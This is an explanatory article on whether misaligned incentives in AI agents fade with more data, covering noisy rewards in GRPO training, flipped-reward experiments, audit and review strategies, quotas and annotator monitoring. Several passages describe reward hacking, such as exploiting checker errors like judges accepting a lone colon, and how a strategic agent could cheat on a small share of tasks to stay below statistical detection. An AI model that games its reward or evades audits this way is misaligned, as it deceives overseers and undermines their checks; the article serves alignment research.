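# When misaligned incentives fade with more data and repetition, and when they do not

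## Three arguments and the ideas behind them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Much of their work concerns incentives. A system that earns reward, approval or further work by doing the wrong thing may learn to do it, or choose to. Researchers have made several arguments that this danger shrinks with more observations or interactions: errors in the reward average out, deception comes to light, and concern for reputation keeps an agent honest. Critics answer that an agent capable of strategy can get around each of these limits. Economists have studied similar questions for more than forty years, mostly about firms, workers and advisers, and much of the theory comes from their work.

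Suppose a company trains a language model on mathematics problems. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that the program marks right. But the program is faulty and may, for example, reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such faults, describes an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. These mistakes would matter less if they averaged out over millions of graded answers.

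Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to an AI assistant, and auditors review the log after several thousand orders. One order at a strange price proves little, but four hundred such orders with the same supplier are much stronger evidence of a problem. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues for such long-horizon audits on the ground that a system's authority can widen in small steps, each reasonable in isolation, so the drift is visible only across many decisions.

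The idea of the adviser comes from economics. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (2024) presents a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser knows the facts and a decision-maker does not. The adviser may share the decision-maker's aims, or may want the same decision whatever the facts. The decision-maker will need advice again, and the adviser cares about being trusted then.

In each case, one party wants a task done and another does it. Economists call them the principal and the agent. Their incentives are misaligned when the agent gains by doing what the principal does not want. The agent need not have desires in any rich sense. A model has a misaligned incentive if long answers earn it more reward than good ones. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified objective for an AI system as this kind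 of principal-agent problem. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, add the two standard reasons why the principal cannot simply fix the problem. The agent may take actions that the principal cannot see (hidden action), or may know things about itself that the principal does not (hidden information). The resulting gap between what the principal intended and what happens is the agency loss.

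### Random and systematic error

The hope that errors average out rests on the law of large numbers: the average of many independent draws from one source converges to that source's mean. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum of n errors grows only like √n. The average is that sum divided by n, so its typical error shrinks like 1/√n. Four times as many draws therefore halve the typical error.

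How much averaging reduces random error depends on how independent the errors are. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI models, acting as judges, together had only about two effective votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. Nine independent judges would cut the random error to a third of a single judge's, but two would cut it only to about 70%.

A second, more important problem is that the average converges to the mean of the source, which may not be the truth. Averaging removes only random error, which JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines as the part of measurement error that over repeated measurements "varies in an unpredictable manner". It does not remove systematic error, which JCGM defines as the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner".

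Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10. Raters' scores scatter around that mark with a standard deviation of 2, and every rater adds a point because the answer sounds confident. The average of n ratings is then 6, plus a bias of 1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2/√n. A rival answer deserves 6.5 but is written plainly, so it gets no bonus. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the two answers compare as follows.

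| Ratings of each answer | Typical random error in the average | Bias | Chance that the worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | practically 100% |

With one rating, the principal is only slightly more likely to prefer the wrong answer than the right one, but with ten thousand, the principal is almost certain to prefer the wrong one. More data makes the choice worse because it reduces the noise that had masked the bias.

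For an agent that learns or plans, the distinction between random and systematic errors depends on what the agent can choose. An error is random here if, given the true quality of the answer, it is independent of everything the agent can choose. It is systematic if it depends on a feature of the agent's behaviour or of the case, so that it recurs. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. This error is systematic, so adding more problems will not cancel it. Some systematic errors are also exploitable, meaning that they reward bad behaviour and the agent can trigger them often enough to learn to do so. For example, the same survey cites AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

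### Repeated games and the value of the future

The adviser's case depends on time, which game theorists model with a repeated game. In a repeated game, the same strategic situation is played many times, so how a player acts now can affect how others treat them later. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

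| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So if they play only once, both defect and earn 1 each, although both would prefer 2 each.

Repetition can change this. Let δ, the discount factor, be the number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later. A δ near 1 means a patient player. (One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round at all.) Suppose both players adopt a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating collects 2 in every round, worth

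2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

A player who defects now collects 3 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 3 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3−2)/(3−1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the cheat's payoff minus the punishment payoff. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and defection 12. At δ = 0.3, defection is worth more, about 3.4 compared with 2.9. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses the same game for AI agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the formula gives 1/3.

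Permanent punishment makes cooperation a stable outcome when δ is high enough, but mutual defection in every round is also stable, and the calculation doesn't determine which one occurs. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose in that round, so both defect. That leaves nothing to lose in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024) lists two requirements besides patience. Players must have enough information for rewards and punishments to depend on what people did, and the punishments must be ones that players would really carry out.

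The usual weakness is imperfect monitoring, where others see only a noisy signal of what the agent did. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether a worker digs hard. Hard digging leads to a good find two times in three, and idling does so one time in three, so a poor find suggests idleness but is far from proving it.

The adviser's case also involves type and reputation. An agent's type is a hidden, lasting characteristic, such as being honest by nature or only when honesty serves its interests. Theorists often include a commitment type, an agent that always acts in one fixed way regardless of its interests. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines reputation as what others believe about the agent's type given its record so far. An agent can therefore try to improve its reputation without changing its type.

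### What a limit claim says

"Errors vanish as the number of ratings grows" is a claim about a limit. It means that for any tolerance, however small, the error is very likely to stay within it once there are enough ratings. It does not specify how many are enough. When the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, the number can be large, and training runs, audits and contracts all produce a limited number of ratings. The theorem is of little use to a principal who needs ten thousand observations but can collect only a hundred.

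Things become stranger when two quantities head for their limits together. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma and add a small flaw: in each round, with probability ε, a false alarm makes both players believe that someone defected, and grim trigger then starts the permanent punishment by accident. Rescale payoffs so that 2 in every round counts as 2. Two players who never intend to defect then earn on average

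1 + (1−δ)/(1−δ(1−ε)).

With a false alarm rate of 1%, this comes to about 1.92 at δ = 0.9, 1.50 at δ = 0.99 and 1.09 at δ = 0.999. Patience made cooperation possible, but here it also erodes the value of cooperation, because a patient player gives more weight to the long stretch after the inevitable false alarm. If ε shrinks to zero with δ fixed, the payoff rises to 2, which is full cooperation, but if δ rises to 1 with ε fixed, the payoff falls to 1, as if nobody had ever cooperated. Both cases could be described as "very patient players with very good monitoring". Wolitzky derives the same collapse in a similar partnership game and shows that a more forgiving rule recovers part of the loss.

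The outcome depends on how ε compares with 1−δ. Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) has a much more general result of the same form, that cooperation is possible when the precision of monitoring is large relative to 1−δ and impossible when it is small. In the same lecture's example of a large population of strangers who meet at random, one standard way of sustaining cooperation fails if the group grows while the players' patience stays fixed, but still works if patience rises fast enough as the group grows.

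Reputation raises the problem in another form. If an agent with discount factor δ earns the same in every round, the rounds after round T carry a share δ^T of its total discounted payoff. At δ = 0.99, everything after round 500 carries less than 1%. A claim about the agent's payoff as δ approaches 1 can therefore be true even if the agent behaves quite differently in the distant future than it did early on. Wolitzky warns against confusing claims about payoffs with claims about long-run behavior, and in some models a patient agent earns a high payoff from its reputation but still eventually loses that reputation.

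### The three arguments

The averaging argument relies on the large number of graded answers in training. Random noise in the grades sometimes rewards a bad answer and sometimes fails a good one. Because it is unrelated to anything the model can choose, it doesn't push the model's behaviour in any lasting direction, whereas real differences in quality push it the same way every time. As grades accumulate, the total effect of quality differences grows in proportion to the number of grades, while the total effect of noise grows only like the square root of that number. Any incentive to answer badly that came from the noise therefore fades in comparison. In the model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly changes how long training takes, provided the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

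The audit argument applies the same arithmetic to conduct. Suppose an honest assistant gets a bad result in 10% of tasks and a cheating one in 15%. Over 100 tasks, the honest assistant has about 10 bad results, give or take 3, so a count of 15 could be bad luck. Over 2,500 tasks, it has about 250, give or take 15, and a count of 375 is too high to be bad luck. The principal can therefore wait and act on the total. Game theorists call this a review strategy, and Wolitzky traces it to work by Roy Radner in 1985. With enough tasks, the principal will almost surely catch a persistent cheat and almost never punish an honest agent. An agent that foresees this has no reason to cheat, and the principal can correct or replace an agent that fails to foresee it.

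The reputation argument requires only that the agent value its future, not that anyone prove past cheating or understand the agent's motives. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe reputation as a form of capital. A good, well-established record attracts more work, so an agent must weigh the income from preserving it against the immediate gain from cheating. In the simplest version, that gain is fixed while the value of future business grows without bound as δ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient agent earns more by being honest. An adviser who hopes to be consulted again then gives good advice today, even without caring about the decision-maker's interests.

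## The case that random reward errors average out

The averaging argument is most precise for training in which a program marks the model's answers, as in the earlier mathematics example. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using such rewards and an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

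### From a grade to an update

One round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

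If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A checker can err in two ways. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

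J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. Among the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J was about 0.90. An AI judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J was about 0.50.

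### Why only the sign of J sets the direction

*Rate or Fate?* derives what such errors do to GRPO. Take one problem, and let p be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the answer is right. The overall pass rate is then

q = (1−p)(1−FNR) + p·FPR = (1−FNR) − Jp,

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ(p) = √(q(1−q)). A right answer passes with probability 1−FNR, so its average advantage is (1−FNR−q)/σ = Jp/σ. A wrong answer passes with probability FPR, which gives it an average advantage of (FPR−q)/σ = −J(1−p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ. A lenient checker raises everyone's reward, but it raises the group mean too, and the subtraction cancels the effect.

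The remaining step is to go from this gap to a change in p. Training acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = log(p/(1−p)). The average push on z is the gap times p(1−p), with a minus sign, because the comparison needs both right and wrong answers to work with. A small change in z in turn moves p by p(1−p) times as much. With η for the learning rate, the size of each step, the two factors multiply to give

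dp/dt = −η J p²(1−p)² / σ(p).

Everything on the right-hand side of the equation except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. If J is positive, p, the share of wrong answers, shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, p drifts with no systematic direction. If J is negative, p grows towards one. *Rate or Fate?* calls this a phase transition because checkers with J = 0.01 and J = −0.01 are almost equally bad but lead to opposite outcomes.

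The formula describes the average path when steps are small. Real groups are finite, so training fluctuates around that path by an amount that shrinks like 1/√G for groups of G answers. Allowing for several distinct ways of being right or wrong multiplies the speed by a positive factor without changing the direction. A model that never produces a right answer (p = 1) stays stuck, however good the checker is, because training has no right answers to reinforce.

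### Rate and end point

*Rate or Fate?* concludes that random noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, so long as J is positive. As a rule of thumb, a checker with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

In this example, a model starts with 50% wrong answers, and each grade is flipped independently with a fixed probability. Flipping 20% of grades gives J = 0.6, and flipping 40% gives J = 0.2. Solving the equation gives these training times, in units of 1/η.

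| Share of wrong answers falls from 50% to | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10.4 | 33 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 75 | 266 |

All three runs reach 1%, as the claim requires, but the slowdown is larger at 1% than at 10%. With 20% flips, training takes about twice as long to reach 10% and almost four times as long to reach 1%. With 40% flips, the factors are about 6 and 13.

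The reason is the division by σ, the spread of rewards. Late in training, nearly all answers are right, so a perfect checker passes nearly all of them. This makes σ small and gives a lone wrong answer a very large negative advantage. A checker that also fails some right answers (false negatives) keeps σ large, so the same wrong answer gets only an ordinary negative advantage. In the long run, p falls like 1/t² without false negatives but only like 1/t with them.

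The same work tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python problems. The researchers flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
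| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

This is good evidence that the sign of J matters, but much weaker evidence about where the runs would end up, because they stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy ones were still behind.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When 87% of answers are wrong, which is roughly the model's starting point, learning under the formula is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. With only false negatives, passes are rare and always go to correct answers, so they stand out. J alone determines the direction of learning, but the speed also depends on σ.

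### Experiments with flipped rewards

In a harsher test that produced the best-known result, Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped rewards by question, so every right answer to a flipped question scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

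It may seem odd that a model can learn when 40% of its lessons are exactly backwards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the algebra for GRPO. If a whole group flips with probability f, its advantages stay as they are with probability 1−f and change sign with probability f. The average is (1−2f) times the clean advantage, which at f = 0.4 leaves a fifth of the clean push, still in the right direction. The cancelling takes place across groups, so it needs many of them. (Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean, but the same cancelling applies to the average reward.)

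Plesner and colleagues ran their own version on short Python problems, redrawing the flips each time a problem came up. Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of its score without flips at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

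Lv and colleagues expected flipping the rewards of single answers to be mostly harmless, because it only makes the reward sparser, but Plesner and colleagues found that it lowered scores more than flipping whole groups did. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped and 0.864 when single answers did, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. The single-answer result rests on two runs, but it fits the theory. Flipping a whole group leaves the spread of its rewards unchanged, while flipping single answers widens the spread late in training and so weakens the training signal.

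Not every model tolerates reward errors as well as Qwen. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% of questions flipped. J was 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning. Plausibly, a model that seldom answers correctly gets little true signal, while the flips add noise to every update. An equation for the average path omits the chance that a run of bad updates ruins the model before the errors average out.

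### Limited budgets and KL penalties

Even when the formula holds, models trained with clean and flipped rewards reach the same end point only with unlimited training. With a fixed budget, the slower learning caused by flips produces a worse model. Suppose a developer stops training when clean rewards would have reduced the share of wrong answers to 1%. In the example above, the model trained with 20% flips would still be wrong about 5% of the time, and the one trained with 40% flips about 17%.

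Longer training doesn't always close the gap either. Many developers add a KL penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the model's distribution of answers moves away from the starting model's. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that for a fixed β the final accuracy is strictly lower with random flips than without. *Rate or Fate?* likewise finds that the penalty replaces the two extremes with a balance point between them, whose position depends on J.

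Depending on β, noisy rewards can lower a model's final accuracy by a lot or by almost nothing. For example, a model might start with 30% right answers and train with a checker that flips 20% of grades. In the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues, it settles at about 86% right when β = 0.5, whereas clean rewards take it to practically 100%. When β = 0.1, it reaches practically 100% with either kind of reward.

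The losses in their experiments vary just as widely. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4 (J = 0.3), Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on a mathematics benchmark and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Part of this may come from the set-up. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and did not use clipping, a common cap on how much one update may change the probability of each piece of text. In a short test, restoring the cap raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Still, J does not predict the size of the loss.

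A developer who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r with (r − FPR)/J, whose average equals the true reward. In the GRPO variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, the subtraction cancels, so the correction simply divides every advantage by J. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor. The correction raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% it reached with clean rewards. It also assumes that the errors are random, so it does not cover errors that the model can learn to exploit.

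### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards, for which J = 0, improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from true rewards. This conflicts with the prediction that a model learns nothing when J = 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, other model families gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

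Researchers have offered three explanations for the gains. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, which caps how much a probability can rise in one update. If the cap is a fifth of the current value, a phrase with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can reach 1 without meeting the cap. Random rewards therefore favour what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

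*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced solid gains, while random ones produced little or nothing. This is strong evidence that memorization inflated the original result, but it doesn't explain what random rewards do to a model that hasn't seen the test.

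The remaining explanation is that some models are already good at the task, and almost any training brings this out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the clipping bias provides a meaningful signal. According to Gupta and Joshi, it concludes that the bias is too small and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama models on some logic tasks that suited them, but not on tasks where they were weak, a pattern that contamination alone would not produce.

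The gains may also be smaller than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models. They argue that some papers understate how good the model was before training, which exaggerates the improvement.

The dispute affects how much we can conclude from the flipped-reward experiments. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. The model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than two points below the run with 40% flips. Most of the climb from 5% to 72% therefore did not require correct grades, and the gap between noisy and clean rewards may be small more because of what the model already knew than because errors cancelled. But training failed at 50% flips, which suggests that the remaining signal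 mattered, since a model that improved under any reward would have improved there too.

Experiments can also understate the harm from noise when some of the supposedly wrong answers are correct. Bridgewater (2026), summarizing work by Zhu and Kang, describes an earlier finding that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only 5%. Many of those answers turned out to be correct, and with properly verified wrong answers, the loss was over 9%.

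In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing models from more than one family, using problems written after the models' training data ends, and comparing the results with those of a run trained on random rewards. If the random-reward run improves just as much, the improvement is not evidence that errors averaged out.

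## The case that enough observation exposes or corrects cheating

The simplest version of the audit argument is a statistical test. Suppose an honest agent's work passes inspection 90% of the time and a cheating agent's passes 88%.

Over n tasks, the honest agent passes 0.9n on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3√n. The cheat passes 0.88n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.325√n. The principal sets a cutoff between the two averages. To have only a 5% chance of condemning an honest agent and a 5% chance of clearing a cheat, the principal needs each average to lie 1.645 standard deviations from the cutoff:

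0.02n = 1.645 × (0.3 + 0.325) × √n, so n ≈ 2,640.

The cutoff is then about 2,351 passes, between the expected totals of 2,376 for an honest agent and 2,323 for a cheating one.

| Cheat's pass rate | Chance of error each way | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5% | 2,640 |
| 88% | 1% | 5,280 |
| 89% | 5% | 10,160 |
| 89.8% | 5% | 246,000 |

Making the test five times as reliable only doubles the number of tasks needed, but halving the gap in pass rates roughly quadruples it. The last row matters most for a strategic agent. An agent that cheats on one task in ten has a pass rate of 89.8%, and the principal needs almost a hundred times as much data to detect it as to detect an agent that cheats on every task.

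Cheating on m tasks lowers the expected count by 0.02m. This drop is less than one standard deviation of an honest agent's count as long as m is below 15√n, which is 1,500 tasks out of 10,000 (15%), or 15,000 out of a million (1.5%). More observation shrinks the share of tasks on which an agent can safely cheat, but the number of such tasks keeps growing. Shrinking the share is good enough if no single act of cheating does much harm.

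### Review strategies

To deter cheating, the principal must also attach consequences to the count. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied relationships with a fixed last round, where cooperation normally unravels backwards from the end. If the relationship is long enough, any efficient arrangement that both sides prefer to the one-round outcome has an approximate equilibrium close to it. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a small amount by deviating, so the result assumes that people ignore small gains.

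Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, removed that assumption by letting the relationship continue indefinitely. The principal uses a review strategy:

1. For R periods, the principal pays the agent a fixed wage, whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes and compares them with a quota, which is the number expected from proper effort minus a margin for bad luck.
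3. If the agent has met the quota, a new review begins.
4. If not, both sides go back to the inefficient one-round arrangement for a penalty phase, and then a new review begins.

The fixed wage shields the risk-averse agent from the luck of individual periods. The margin has to grow faster than √R, so that honest agents almost never fail, but more slowly than R, so that the slack becomes a negligible share of the work. For example, with a success rate of 90% and a margin of R^0.6, the margin at R = 100 is about 16 successes, or about five standard deviations. At R = 10,000, it is about 250 successes, which is more than eight standard deviations but only 2.5% of the tasks.

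Radner proves that for any tolerance there is a review length, and then a level of patience, at which these strategies form an equilibrium and both sides come within that tolerance of their efficient payoffs. A longer review requires more patience because it delays the penalty. At δ = 0.99, a penalty 100 periods away keeps 37% of its weight, but one 1,000 periods away keeps only 0.004%. If a principal lengthens the review to get better evidence, the agent may therefore stop caring about the result.

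Radner points out that the scheme also gives bad incentives near the end of each review. An agent who has already met the quota, or can no longer reach it, has no reason to work until the next review. In the test above, an honest agent reaches 2,351 passes after about 2,612 tasks on average and can then idle through the last 28. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls. The proof also assumes that luck is independent from period to period, so it would not carry over in general if the agent learned something at the start that stayed relevant throughout.

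Later work suggests that long blocks contribute little. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare schemes that hide results from the agent, as long reviews can, with schemes that openly adjust the agent's prospects after every period. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the efficiency loss shrinks as the same power of 1−δ under both. Pooling many periods makes the evidence more precise but also requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel. When the agent has finitely many actions, the loss shrinks like √(1−δ), so halving it requires cutting 1−δ to a quarter of its value. Hiding the results improves on this by at most a logarithmic factor. The result requires signals that can distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Without such signals, long reviews can be much better.

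### Quotas on what an agent may report

Quotas deal with hidden information, such as how much a decision matters to the agent, whereas review strategies deal with hidden action. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that a principal who knows how often each answer should be true can get nearly honest reports by requiring the agent's answers to match those frequencies.

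Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a vote between two people. Each may favour either option, strongly or weakly, and all four cases are equally likely. When the two disagree, the better decision is the one favoured by whoever feels more strongly. In a single vote, both would claim to feel strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore link many such votes and require each person to report each of the four cases on exactly a quarter of them. Anyone who falsely claims to feel strongly about one vote then has one fewer such claim for the votes they do feel strongly about. As the number of votes grows, the true frequency of each case approaches a quarter, so the share of votes on which the quota forces people to misreport approaches zero.

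*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a flaw in the original theorem. Suppose an agent must report A, B and C once each over three cases, but the truth is A, A, B. The agent can meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C, B. But if treating the second case as a C would be very bad for the agent, the agent prefers to report A, B, C, which takes two lies. With m possible answers, the agent may lie up to m−1 times as often as the quota requires. The share of lies still goes to zero, so the main conclusion holds.

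*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) bounds the error when data are limited. If a doctor has 200 patients and a quota for each of three medications, at most 10% of the patients on average get the wrong one. That bound reflects sampling luck, so it shrinks as the number of patients grows. But if the regulator's quota underestimates the need for one medication by one percentage point, this systematic error can leave up to nearly 2% of patients with the wrong medication, however many patients there are.

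Quotas can correct an agent who chooses something too often, but not one who gains more from choosing it in the wrong cases. A doctor might gain 3 from prescribing a painkiller to a patient who needs it and 1 from prescribing it to a patient who doesn't. Without a quota, this doctor prescribes it to everyone. With one, the doctor prescribes it to those who need it. If the gains are reversed, perhaps because patients who don't need the drug pay more for it, the doctor still meets the quota but fills it with the wrong patients. The exact condition, called cyclical monotonicity, is that the agent can't gain by swapping decisions among cases when each case has the decision the principal wants. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that without it, no scheme that links the decisions reaches the principal's target, even if there are unlimited cases and the principal can pay the agent.

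### How fast data brings the principal to the first best

In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) calculate how fast a principal approaches the first best, the outcome if the agent's conduct were fully visible, as data accumulates. In their model, the agent chooses an action once, the principal sees n independent signals of it, and pay depends on the signals. The agent dislikes risk, so the principal has to raise the average wage to compensate for any pay that varies with luck. If conduct were visible, the principal would pay a flat wage for honest work. The extra cost of imperfect monitoring is roughly proportional to how much an honest agent's satisfaction varies with luck.

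With linear pay, every small fluctuation in the average signal changes the wage. The variance of an average of n signals shrinks like 1/n, and so does the extra cost. With a two-level wage, fluctuations affect pay only if they move the score across a cutoff. The chance that an honest agent falls below the cutoff and loses the high wage shrinks exponentially with n.

The best cutoff is lenient, just above the score expected of a cheat. A cutoff below that score would let most cheats pass. Just above it, an honest agent fails only through extraordinarily bad luck, while nearly all cheats still fail if there is enough data. The few cheats who pass matter less, because a slightly larger gap between the two wages makes up for the small loss of deterrence.

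In general, the extra cost under the best scheme shrinks like e^(−nD). D is the KL divergence, a measure of how different the cheat's signals look from honest ones, for the cheating action that is hardest to detect. In the earlier test,

D = 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) ≈ 0.0021.

Once n is large, cutting the extra cost tenfold takes about 1,100 more tasks with the lenient cutoff and about 4,270 more with a cutoff halfway between 88% and 90%. With linear pay, it takes ten times as many tasks as before.

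The advantage can appear early if the signals are informative. In one example from Frick and colleagues, each signal is the agent's effort, 0 or 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and honest work would cost the principal 16.1 with perfect monitoring. Their formulas give these extra costs:

| Signals | Extra cost, linear pay | Extra cost, best two-level wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | at most 0.58 |
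| 20 | 0.65 | at most 0.004 |
| 40 | 0.32 | less than 0.000001 |

None of this relies on terrible punishments. The low wage stays moderate, but a cheat gets it almost every time.

### Checking the people who label AI training data

AI companies pay people to compare pairs of model answers and then train models on their choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to those workers. In its model, an annotator judges some share of the pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The company wants to know that share, but people legitimately disagree about which answer is better, so a careful annotator's label can still differ from an expert's.

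This makes expert checks expensive. On three of four datasets, the company would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error rates to a reasonable level, even under optimistic assumptions. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week. Liu and colleagues remark that a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

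Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether their answers match. Suppose a fully careful annotator still has to guess on 10% of the repeated pairs. That annotator's answers would match 95% of the time, compared with 86% for an annotator who is careful on only 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest. By the formula at the start of this section, the company would need about 107 repeated pairs to tell the two apart with 5% error each way. If it compared their answers with an expert's instead, and they agreed with the expert 65% and 62% of the time because many pairs are close calls, it would need about 2,780 checks.

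The method depends heavily on carelessness being random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes because their labels are consistent, so repeated labels don't reveal systematic error.

Frick and colleagues assume a finite list of actions, so there is always a least detectable way to cheat, and enough data exposes it. Liu and colleagues find that the ranking of pay schemes reverses when an annotator can slack off by any amount, however small. Under a bonus with a cutoff, the annotator aims only slightly above the cutoff, and aims closer to it as the data grows. With n checks, the company's loss shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and like 1/n under linear pay, and no other scheme improves on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks cuts the loss about 14-fold under the bonus and 100-fold under linear pay.

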